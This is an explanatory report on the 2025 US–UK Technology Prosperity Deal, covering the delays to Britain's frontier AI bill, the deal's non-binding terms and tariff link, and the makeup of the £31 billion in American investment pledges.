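# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, American AI investment and the political cost of British frontier AI rules

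## British plans for a frontier AI law before the deal

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a non-binding memorandum between the United States and the United Kingdom on artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, mostly for AI infrastructure such as data centres. The British government was already counting on technology investment for economic growth. It had also promised a law on the few companies, nearly all American, that develop the most powerful AI models. The investment could make that law harder to pass, because ministers who depend on a company's investment have more to lose by regulating it. The law was already late when the two governments signed the deal, so judging the deal's influence requires knowing what had happened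 to the bill before then.

### Frontier AI and voluntary testing

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or answer a chemistry question, unlike a narrow system built only to read hospital scans. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are unremarkable today. Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, described the developers that had accepted Britain's voluntary testing arrangements as "all the frontier AI labs based in America" plus DeepMind, a London company that Google owns (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). A British frontier law would therefore apply almost entirely to American-owned firms,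 however it was worded.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests these models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour ministers renamed it in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the state should do this work because companies' own safety research follows no common standard, and because tests bearing on national security need "very sensitive knowledge" that only governments have. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government abolished that department in 2026, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office.

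AISI is not a regulator. As the British technology trade association techUK (2024) explained, the institute treats its test results as early warnings of harm and does not certify models as safe or unsafe. If its testers find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, they can tell the developer but cannot stop the release.

Governments' access to frontier models for testing depends on voluntary promises. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to let several governments evaluate their frontier models before deployment, according to Jackson (2025), *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. A second summit in Seoul in 2024 produced further commitments. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and a worse relationship with the government, but faces no penalty.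 It can also decide which version of a model to hand over and how long testers get with it, and a rival that never made the promise has no obligation to give access. A law could settle those points, apply to every developer that met its definition, and give an authority the power to enforce it. Britain was still relying on promises in May 2026, when an MP asked ministers whether it was time to review "our voluntary approach", according to *Artificial Intelligence* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

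### The narrow bill of 2024

The idea of a statutory duty predated the Labour government. In February 2024 Sunak's ministers set out their "initial thinking" on binding requirements for frontier developers. They accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems but said they would not rush to legislate, Computer Weekly reported. Kyle, then in opposition, went further that month and proposed a statutory code that would oblige companies to share information from their tests, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In June, Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

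Labour won the election in July. When King Charles read out the new government's programme for the coming session of Parliament on 17 July, the promise had already softened to a statement that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for frontier developers. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives the title of a bill in square brackets beside most measures, but not beside the sentence on AI. Newspapers had widely expected an AI bill, as the law firm Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* noted, but DSIT got two bills on other subjects. This first sign of hesitation came more than three months before the American election that returned Donald Trump to office.

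On 5 November, Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the planned law would make the voluntary commitments statutory, with "compulsion" to submit models for testing before release, and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with some independence from ministers. This was a heavier duty than the one he had described in opposition, which would have required developers to hand over their own test results but not their models. The law would still be much narrower than the European Union's AI Act, and existing regulators would continue to deal with AI in medicine, energy and other sectors. Computing reported that Kyle also told technology companies he would not let the law become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which every interested party adds its own clause.

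One exchange in that hearing anticipated much of the later argument. Lord Strasburger asked whether American developers might group Britain with the EU if it legislated. Kyle, the technology secretary, replied that his approach to regulation differed from the EU's, but did not address how the companies might react. He had already told the committee that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at a recent investment summit was directly related to AI. He was therefore claiming AI investment as a government success in the same session as he promised compulsion, and he gave no sign of seeing a conflict between the two.

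The next day, 6 November, hours after Trump's victory, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that the law would come within the next year. Reports differ on how firm this was. According to Tech Monitor, he promised to present a bill in the current parliamentary session. According to the *Financial Times* account, in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he promised it in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. A minister repeated the commitment to "new, binding requirements" in the Lords on 21 November, as recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

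Kyle had called the voluntary arrangement "a good code" that was working, but on 3 December he explained to MPs why he still wanted to legislate, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He argued that nobody "could go on TV and justify" leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies themselves. He also reassured the industry that he was "merely" giving existing commitments a legal basis. The department later asked for a correction to the transcript, saying that by "the voluntary code" Kyle had meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. Those commitments are statements of intent, so someone would have had to turn them into definitions and duties that a court could apply.

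### The delay of February 2025

Press reports had said the bill would arrive before Christmas 2024, but neither the bill nor the public consultation due to precede it had appeared by then. On 10 January 2025, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), the government told MPs that it still meant to legislate. The law firm Wiggin reported that the government would consult shortly on a "highly targeted" law, and another firm, Burges Salmon, gave spring 2025 as the expected date. On 13 January, the government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In the foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A spring consultation left little chance of a bill before summer. This matters for the question of cause, because the timetable had in effect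 already slipped by 13 January, a week before Trump took office but two months after his election.

Washington's position then changed quickly. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and called for an approach that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", as Jackson quoted him. Starmer did not attend. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, which 66 other countries signed, including China, France, India and Canada, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The refusal put Britain on the American side of a public disagreement about how to govern AI, but it did not alter the planned bill.

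During the summit, the science minister, Lord Vallance, gave evidence in London. An MP asked whether Trump's repeal of the Biden order had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance replied that "There is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. The transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), also records him confirming that legislation would come and would cover only frontier models. He was cautious because he thought it "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules for a global technology, and he said Britain was looking for common ground with both the EU and the United States.

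On 24 February The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) gave a more political explanation. Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill would not appear before the summer because ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. One senior figure said there were still "no hard proposals", while another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers had held it back, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. City AM reported that Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had already drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment, seven months before the deal.

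The evidence for these motives is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because much of the later coverage relies on the same *Guardian* report, whose sources were anonymous. Those sources also disagreed about whether a finished bill existed. If it did, politics stopped it, but if there were no firm proposals, American displeasure can only have slowed work that was already behind. Vallance's answer on 11 February fits the second version better, although a minister can truthfully deny having a bill while drafts circulate in the department. There were also technical reasons for slow drafting. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed out that experts disagreed on which risks were most pressing and that nobody was sure how best to evaluate future systems.

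A DSIT spokesperson said publicly that the government still intended to legislate, that it was refining proposals which would "incentivise innovation and investment", and that a consultation would follow "in due course". As described, the proposals now aimed partly to attract investment, although the law had begun as a safety measure.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, said in March that she had understood the bill was coming soon but now doubted it. Jackson reported that her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to attacks by Vance and Elon Musk on Europe's approach to AI. Onwurah suspected this but had no document to prove it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own AI bill on 4 March, though it had little prospect of becoming law. He accused the government of "siding instead with the US and Big Tech",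 in a remark quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

### A later and wider bill

In April Vallance was still telling the Lords that the government was refining its proposals and wanted them to be proportionate (Hansard, 2025). According to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025), published on 7 June, ministers had delayed the law again, this time in favour of a larger bill that would cover copyright as well as safety.

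The copyright dispute is about whether AI companies may train their models on books, music and journalism without the owners' permission. It had delayed an unrelated measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, for months before that bill became law on 19 June with very few provisions on copyright. Parliament instead gave the government nine months to produce an economic impact assessment and a report on its options, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The AI bill was a natural place to settle the dispute, but adding copyright to it undid Kyle's promise to the industry of a narrow bill. His version would have affected a handful of companies and, by his account, required only what they had already agreed to do. A bill that also covered copyright would affect publishers, musicians and many more developers, and it could hardly go forward before the government had reported.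 This was a domestic reason for delay that would have applied without American pressure, though American developers had a great deal at stake.

The government had still not introduced a bill on 25 June 2025, when the minister Chris Bryant told MPs, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 21 July Lord Holmes was still asking in the Lords when the consultation would appear (Hansard, 2025). The promise remained unmet when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, and PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* urged her to keep it.

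The deal came later that month, so it cannot have caused a delay that began the previous winter, but the two may well share a cause. If ministers held back a safety bill in February to please Washington and attract AI companies, they had the same reasons to seek an agreement with Washington that came with those companies' money. The bill's continued absence after September 2025 would then be weak evidence that the deal stopped it, because the bill might have remained delayed without the deal. It is still unclear whether the deal and the investment prolonged the delay or turned a postponement into a decision not to legislate. Better evidence would be a minister or official citing the deal or the pledges as a reason to hold back, an American threat tied to frontier rules, or a bill that had started to move again and then stopped.

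## What the deal says and what it commits Britain to

The Technology Prosperity Deal contains no promise about frontier AI legislation, mentions no bill and creates no legal obligations, so any effect on British law has to be indirect. Such an effect could come from a vague line about AI policy or from a condition that ties the whole agreement to a separate negotiation about tariffs.

The deal's text, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, sets out four areas of cooperation: AI, civil nuclear energy, quantum technology and "Foundations for Frontier Innovation". The last covers the protection of sensitive research, 6G mobile networks, navigation and timing systems, and private investment, but not frontier AI, despite its name. In all four areas, the governments almost always state what they "intend" to do rather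 than what they will do.

### The AI list

The AI part has eight items, three of them about scientific research. American agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, would run joint programmes with DSIT and with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. Subjects include cancer, rare diseases and fusion energy. The two countries would also work together on automated laboratories, and NASA would develop AI models for space missions with the UK Space Agency. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025) assesses the memorandum for BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade association, and counts 27 commitments in it. Lentini and Adam pointed out that the National Science Foundation and UKRI had already signed an agreement on joint research in 2023, and asked what the new programmes would add.

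The wording on infrastructure is weaker than the publicity about data centres would suggest. The introduction to the list describes the governments collaborating closely in the "build-out of powerful AI infrastructure", but the item itself refers only to "exploring opportunities" to build secure infrastructure and support new hardware. It does not specify a site, a sum of money or a quantity of chips or electricity. An item on training workers is just as general.

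The governments also intend to promote American and British AI exports that offer "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. Hersey (2025), in *US, UK tech deal reveals regulation, policy, safety ventures*, traced the phrase to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. The provision covers both countries' exports, but American companies sell far more of the stack than British ones do. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that with the deal "the United States is exporting its world-class tech stack", according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). Britain thus agreed to help promote the kind of model that a frontier law would regulate, which is slightly awkward, although governments often promote and regulate the same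 industry.

The item closest to frontier AI concerns AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two bodies would develop standards and better ways to measure AI models, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The item does not cover when testing should happen or whether a developer may refuse it, so AISI's access to models still depended on the companies' voluntary promises. The partnership predates the deal. Lentini and Adam noted that the two countries' institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and that they had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses in those companies' models.

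The two governments described this item differently. The White House's announcement said that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, and put standards first. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* stressed the science of AI security and "the safety of our citizens". The memorandum's phrase, "secure AI innovation", is broad enough to cover both descriptions. Compulsory testing of the kind Kyle proposed in 2024 would not conflict with any of these statements, and might give AISI more findings to share.

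### "Pro-innovation AI policy frameworks"

The remaining item, a single line, is the most directly relevant to legislation. The governments intend to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and on helping people and businesses adopt American and British AI. The memorandum does not define "pro-innovation".

On the mildest reading, the deal required Britain to change nothing. The preamble lists "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes" among the things the two countries already have in common, so the United States agreed that British law as it stood in September 2025 fitted that description. That law included two measures that American officials disliked: the Online Safety Act of 2023, which obliges online services to act against illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media services and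 online marketplaces. Sunak's government had also called its own approach to AI regulation "pro-innovation" in 2023, and it still considered binding rules for frontier AI a year later.

American officials use "pro-innovation" more narrowly. Kratsios said the deal would help in "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide", and the administration he serves had spent the year criticising European regulation. In this sense, a pro-innovation policy avoids new duties on American developers. A British minister who introduced such duties would break no promise but could expect American officials to quote that wording in response.

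Some businesses read it much the same way. Lentini and Adam reported that some members of BritishAmerican Business thought British AI policy risked stifling innovation, and wanted it to differ from the EU's, especially where EU rules cause friction with the United States. Lentini and Adam saw the item as an opening for "a more lenient, innovation-focused AI policy", provided it balanced risks and safety. The CBI, Britain's largest employers' group, found the inclusion of AI policy frameworks "particularly encouraging" but did not say what it wanted them to contain.

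*U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concluded that the memorandum does not commit either government to specific changes in law or policy. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan had paired innovation with "regulation, safety and assurance", but Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, was concerned to find none of that language in the memorandum. She thought the challenge for Britain was to keep attracting investment without compromising its own regulatory principles.

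A comparison with the nuclear section supports the milder reading. In that section, the governments name the three regulators involved and set targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site. They also aim for "harmonized" regulation of fusion energy. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) reports that they announced a joint statement on regulating fusion in September 2026. When the negotiators wanted regulators to change their practices, they specified who should act and how fast. The AI line names no regulator, rule or date, so it is poor evidence that Britain gave up its frontier bill in exchange for the deal, although a published text cannot rule out a private assurance.

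### Legal status and the link to tariffs

In Section III of the memorandum, the governments state that it creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither of them to spend money. Kanishka Narayan, then a DSIT minister, confirmed this in January 2026 and called the deal "a political and policy-level understanding", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). No court could enforce what the memorandum says about AI policy against Britain, nor could Britain make the United States deliver any of the joint research. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'*, a hostile commentary, compared the text with an ordinary commercial contract, found no payment terms and hardly any deadlines, and concluded that it was not a deal.

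Two sentences in the memorandum protect British law. One leaves the countries' existing agreements unaffected, and the other provides that cooperation should take place within "applicable national legislation". If Parliament passed a frontier AI law, joint work under the memorandum would have to comply with it.

Either government can end the arrangement by giving written notice. The memorandum would then lapse on a date both agree or, failing that, 180 days after the notice arrived. The notice period gives Britain little security because Section III also contains an easier way to stop cooperation.

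The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff framework the two countries announced on 8 May 2025. According to Lentini and Adam's summary, most British goods face a baseline American tariff of 10% under that framework, while British cars and aerospace products face lower tariffs than Washington had threatened. Each side also gave the other's farm products better access to its market. The framework's general terms, published by the White House (2025), are not legally binding and leave much to later negotiation. Shortly before Trump's state visit that September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee reported that the timetable for carrying them out was still unclear.

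The technology deal therefore depends on progress in a second non-binding agreement. The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge it, so each government can decide for itself. If American officials are unhappy about food standards or steel, they can withhold cooperation on AI research and model testing without notice by deciding that the condition has not been met. Washington held the deal back in December 2025, when its reported complaints included trade barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*.

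Under the clause, either country could declare itself dissatisfied, but Britain had more to lose. The tariff framework set the terms for British exports to the United States, and British ministers had presented the technology deal as a major success.

A frontier AI law is not among the conditions, and passing one would not automatically suspend the deal. But the clause is vague enough that Washington could cite AI rules as it can cite steel, especially as the Economic Prosperity Deal includes shared intentions on digital trade. The clause is a more plausible source of pressure than the line on policy frameworks because it gives the United States something to withhold.

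The clause also delayed the arrangements for running the deal. The governments planned to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, and to hold formal talks within twelve months and annually after that. Lentini and Adam expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, six months after the signing, but the deadline runs from the operative date, which nobody had fixed. When an MP asked about the group in April 2026, Narayan said the governments were still discussing governance and timelines (Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer). According to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), the department reported in June that talks between ministers were continuing but did not say that the group existed.

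### The missing investment pledges

The American companies' pledges do not appear in the memorandum. The closest it comes is a general intention to collaborate on "securing and scaling private capital" for advanced technologies. Hogan Lovells stated that the pledges were not part of the deal.

The British government encouraged people to think of the pact and the investment together. Its press release of 16 September, two days before the signing, announced the pact and £31 billion of investment under one headline and said the deal was "already bearing fruit". Much of the coverage then treated them as one. ITPro's *'It’s a strikingly unequal partnership'* referred to a "$42 billion agreement", although the governments had not agreed to spend anything. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, described the deal as a set of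 agreements that included Microsoft's and Google's investments.

No clause in the memorandum makes the money conditional on British AI policy, and the companies undertake nothing in it, so a frontier AI law would not release them from any obligation. A company that disliked such a law could still cut its plans, and Britain could not use the memorandum to make it build. Any pressure from the investment on British regulation therefore has to come from the companies' own decisions and from ministers' expectations about them.

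### What Parliament could examine

On the day of the signing, Common Dreams quoted the trade campaigner Nick Dearden as saying, "We don't know what we have given away." The published text contains no concession on tax, competition or online safety, which partly answers his complaint. But Parliament had few ways to find out whether there were any unpublished commitments, because the government had chosen a memorandum rather than a treaty.

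Before ratifying a treaty, the government must normally lay it before both Houses for 21 sitting days under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Lords can object, but ministers may ratify anyway if they explain why. The Commons can, in theory, delay ratification indefinitely by objecting repeatedly. These rules do not apply to a memorandum. According to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a procedural guide, the government need not notify Parliament of one, and MPs have no established route for debating it.

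Governments of both parties have defended this freedom. According to a peer speaking in the Lords, a Conservative minister denied in 2022 that there had "ever been a constitutional convention" of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements or submitting them for scrutiny (Parallel Parliament, 2022). In April 2026 the Labour minister Baroness Chapman said that memoranda are treated like other statements of government policy. She added that ministers might need to bring important ones to Parliament's attention but would have to keep some confidential (Parallel Parliament, *Treaties*, 2026).

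In a debate that March, Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee on international agreements, objected that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form and not on its importance (Parallel Parliament, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026). The extra time governments allow for free trade agreements does not extend to smaller technology deals, to memoranda, or to what he called the "very important understandings on tariffs" with the United States. Lord Hannay, a member of the same committee, said that governments frequently used memoranda to evade the treaty procedure. Goldsmith acknowledged that the treaty procedure is itself weak, because 21 sitting days are too few for a serious inquiry into an important treaty and governments tend not to give the Commons time for a debate.

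Both agreements with the United States fell into this gap. UK Parliament's *General Terms for the UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (2025) records that Goldsmith's committee examined those terms by exchanging letters with the business secretary in July and August 2025. MPs put written questions about the technology deal to DSIT and got short answers, several of them nearly identical. Some of the paperwork was never public. Lentini and Adam learned that the two governments were sharing implementation guides internally, and they asked for the guides to be published.

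In March 2026 the campaign group Foxglove demanded that ministers disclose what part Peter Mandelson had played in the deal as ambassador to Washington. Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that he still held a stake in the lobbying firm Global Counsel as late as February 2026, and noted that the firm had listed OpenAI and Palantir as clients in 2024. These links are a reason to ask for the negotiating papers, but they are not evidence that any client influenced the wording.

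Parliament held no inquiry into the text. An inquiry would have been the natural occasion to ask ministers what they understood by "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and whether a testing law would be compatible with them. Without one, ministers could sign the deal without defining the phrase. But a memorandum that Parliament never approved does not restrict what Parliament may later enact.

### First reactions

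Starmer called the deal "a generational step change" in relations with the United States, and Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, called it a vote of confidence in British AI. She also told the BBC that the government had given AI companies no guarantees on copyright, according to Pinsent Masons.

The technology industry body techUK welcomed the deal in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), expecting it to give British researchers and start-ups access to American computing power, data and joint projects. techUK read the memorandum as favouring both pro-innovation regulation and safety, but warned that the governments had yet to settle which projects would go ahead, who would lead them and how much money they would get.

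BritishAmerican Business called the deal "a meaningful step" but criticised its lack of enforceability, timelines and measurable targets. In recommendations that went well beyond the text, Lentini and Adam suggested that the ministerial working group should discuss removing policies that hinder innovation and investment, for example by reconsidering the Digital Services Tax, which the memorandum never mentions. Within two months of the signing, a business group was therefore citing the deal's general aims to argue against an existing British measure, and a company that opposed a frontier AI law could do the same.

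Critics were more concerned with the balance of power. John Bates, chief executive of the software company SER Group, told ITPro that the deal was "a strikingly unequal partnership" which could leave Britain as little more than an outsourcing hub for American cloud companies. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology firm UST, acknowledged that the deal could compress a decade of building into a couple of years, but said that most of the capital was American and that British customers might find it hard to change suppliers later: "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." City AM's *The UK’s Tech Prosperity Deal is a high-stakes gamble* also described a risk that Britain would become a junior partner.

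These objections are mostly about the investment. Nearly every item in the memorandum itself applies to both countries. The inequality is in who owns the chips, data centres and models, and Britain would have faced that without signing anything. RUSI's researchers came closest to connecting the investment with the memorandum. They found it unclear what the American companies had received for their money, and complained that the state visit had pushed aside difficult debates about tax, AI safety and data protection. They thought courting the companies might put British regulatory power at risk, but did not identify any term of the agreement that would do so.

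## The investment pledges and the government's growth plan

The American companies' pledges were small relative to the British economy, but by September 2025 ministers had made AI and data centres a large part of their case that growth was coming.

### What makes up the £31 billion

The UK government published the £31 billion figure with a list of companies and gave an investment sum for most of them. It did not show how it reached the total, but these sums add up to about £31.4 billion, so they are probably the ones it counted.

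| Company | Sum | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion ($30 billion) | 2025 to 2028 | AI data centres, a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, and running costs |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years | A data centre at Waltham Cross, research and engineering, including DeepMind |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing | £1.5 billion | Not given | Data centre capacity and operations, partly in Scotland |
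| Salesforce, a business software company | £1.4 billion | To 2030 | Its British business and new research teams |
| AI Pathfinder, a computing provider | Over £1 billion | Not given | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock, an asset manager | £500 million | Not given | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI, which prepares training data | £39 million | Two years | A larger London headquarters |
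| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | No sum in the list | Not given | 120,000 chips, installed with partners, and money for start-ups |
| OpenAI with Nscale, a British data centre company | No sum in the list | Not given | Stargate UK, a project to run AI models in Britain |

Microsoft accounts for 70% of the £31 billion total. It classed $15 billion of its $30 billion as capital spending, meaning buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. The other half would pay for ongoing operations, including the 6,000 people it already employed in Britain. Fortune (2025) put the split at $15.5 billion for capital and $15.1 billion for maintaining and growing those operations. On either version, about a third of the £31 billion was for running a business that had been in Britain for four decades.

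Google's £5 billion combines capital spending with research and engineering, and the government did not publish the proportions. It includes the opening of the Waltham Cross data centre, so at least one project was complete before the announcement. The government attributed the whole £31 billion to American companies, although AI Pathfinder is British. It left out earlier pledges of about £1 billion from CoreWeave and $4 billion from Salesforce. The same press release lists Amazon's £8 billion and Oracle's $5 billion as older commitments, and the arithmetic suggests that the total excludes them too.

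Nvidia's contribution is easy to count twice. Nvidia (2025) announced that it and its partners would invest "up to £11 billion" in British data centres by the end of 2026. It named CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale as partners and mentioned BlackRock's £500 million, so the £11 billion must include some spending that those companies also announced themselves. According to ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster*, the sum consists of chip orders and construction by Nvidia's partners. Much of it would therefore be income for Nvidia. RUSI listed the £11 billion beside Microsoft's £22 billion and Google's £5 billion, which add up to £38 billion, well above the official total for all companies. Nvidia also pledged £2 billion for British start-ups, which the government mentioned without giving the amount.

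OpenAI did not put a figure on its part in Stargate UK. Nscale would own the data centres and OpenAI would run its models in them, so OpenAI was closer to a customer than an investor. Nscale (2025) committed to installing up to 58,640 Nvidia chips across its projects with Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The larger totals quoted that week

The day after the £31 billion announcement, the government raised its headline figure to £150 billion. The UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* lists nearly all the AI pledges again, along with bank offices, an oil refinery, warehouses and small nuclear reactors. Three-fifths of the total, £90 billion, was money that one investment firm, Blackstone, was "aiming" to invest over ten years. Blackstone's own figure was £100 billion, which included an earlier £10 billion pledge for data centres at Blyth in Northumberland,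 according to the government's notes. An investment firm can meet part of such an aim by buying existing companies and buildings, which adds nothing to the country's stock of equipment.

Starmer gave a third figure at Chequers on 18 September, "£250 billion flowing both ways across the Atlantic", quoted by Kaye in *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*. The highest figure in the government's notes is £280 billion, which includes British companies' plans to invest in the United States and about £60 billion that the British state expected to spend with American suppliers over five years. British public bodies already spent about £10 billion a year with those suppliers, so about £50 billion of the £60 billion would continue existing spending.

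Informed readers confused these totals. Lentini and Adam described the £150 billion as money for "AI infrastructure and joint research", although most of it was for neither. The government's running totals are also hard to compare. It counted £44 billion for AI and technology between the 2024 election and the state visit, and later gave £68 billion as the sum pledged since January 2025. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some pledges twice.

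### How ministers tied growth to AI

The government had committed itself to AI as a source of growth eight months before the deal. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 contained 50 actions, including building computing capacity, opening up public data, training workers and using AI in hospitals. Horton (2025) reports in *UK government promises to revolutionise public services through AI* that the launch came with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5% a year. If fully realised, those gains would be worth an average of £47 billion a year to Britain.

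The plan also relied on private money. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response* cited more than £25 billion of data centre investment that companies had announced since July 2024, and promised to "crowd in" more. Three companies pledged another £14 billion alongside the plan, £12 billion of it from the data centre developer Vantage. The government credited Vantage with more than 11,500 jobs. Two days later, the UK government (2025) explained that over 10,000 of these were construction jobs spread over a decade, and that some of the investment depended on planning permission and on when the sites could connect to the grid.

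The plan's AI Growth Zones were meant to address slow planning and delayed power, which the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* identifies as the biggest barriers to building AI data centres. Inside a zone, developers get faster planning decisions, quicker grid connections and, in Scotland and North East England, cheaper electricity. Each zone also receives £5 million of public money to encourage local use of AI. By January 2026 there were five zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, North East England and Lanarkshire. A zone must be able to support more than 500 megawatts of data centres, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). All the data centres in Britain together have a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts.

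In its January 2026 progress report, the UK government described the zones as "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". In *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, Parliament's science office, POST, more cautiously describes the same figures as planned investment and expected jobs.

The North East zone, which the government announced with the deal, shows how loose such figures can be. Ministers said it could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, acknowledged that the sum was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the full amount. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised the group on its report, adds that ten large data centres in the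 region had received planning permission six months before the designation, and that nobody had plans for more.

The investment would create few permanent jobs for its size. Clark and colleagues note that Blackstone's £10 billion campus at Blyth should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, which comes to £25 million of investment per job. Construction would temporarily employ more people. The government put the figure for the whole zone at more than 5,000 jobs.

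Ministers nevertheless presented the investment as proof that their economic policy was working. Kyle, by then business secretary, called the state visit pledges "a clear sign that our Plan for Growth is delivering". In June 2026, Starmer (2026) said in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* that a former soap factory in Warrington, which had been a symbol of a community left behind, was becoming an AI data centre and would bring skilled jobs. Such statements make data centres part of the government's promise to particular towns, so the loss of one would be a local news story as well as an economic one.

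The companies had plenty of chances to make their case in private. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. The finding does not establish that anyone used those meetings to argue against a frontier law.

### The economic weight of the pledges

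A rough calculation compares the pledges on the official list with the size of the British economy. It uses round figures of £3 trillion for yearly gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and £300 billion for yearly business investment.

Microsoft pledged £22 billion over four years, or £5.5 billion a year, and Google pledged £5 billion over two years, or £2.5 billion a year. Salesforce's pledge comes to about £0.3 billion a year. CoreWeave, AI Pathfinder and BlackRock gave no dates for their combined £3 billion, but spending it over two years would add £1.5 billion a year. The pledges would then total about £9.8 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, and fall below £6 billion a year after the first two years.

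About £2.75 billion of the yearly total is Microsoft's running costs. The remaining £7 billion equals a little over 2% of what businesses in Britain invest each year.

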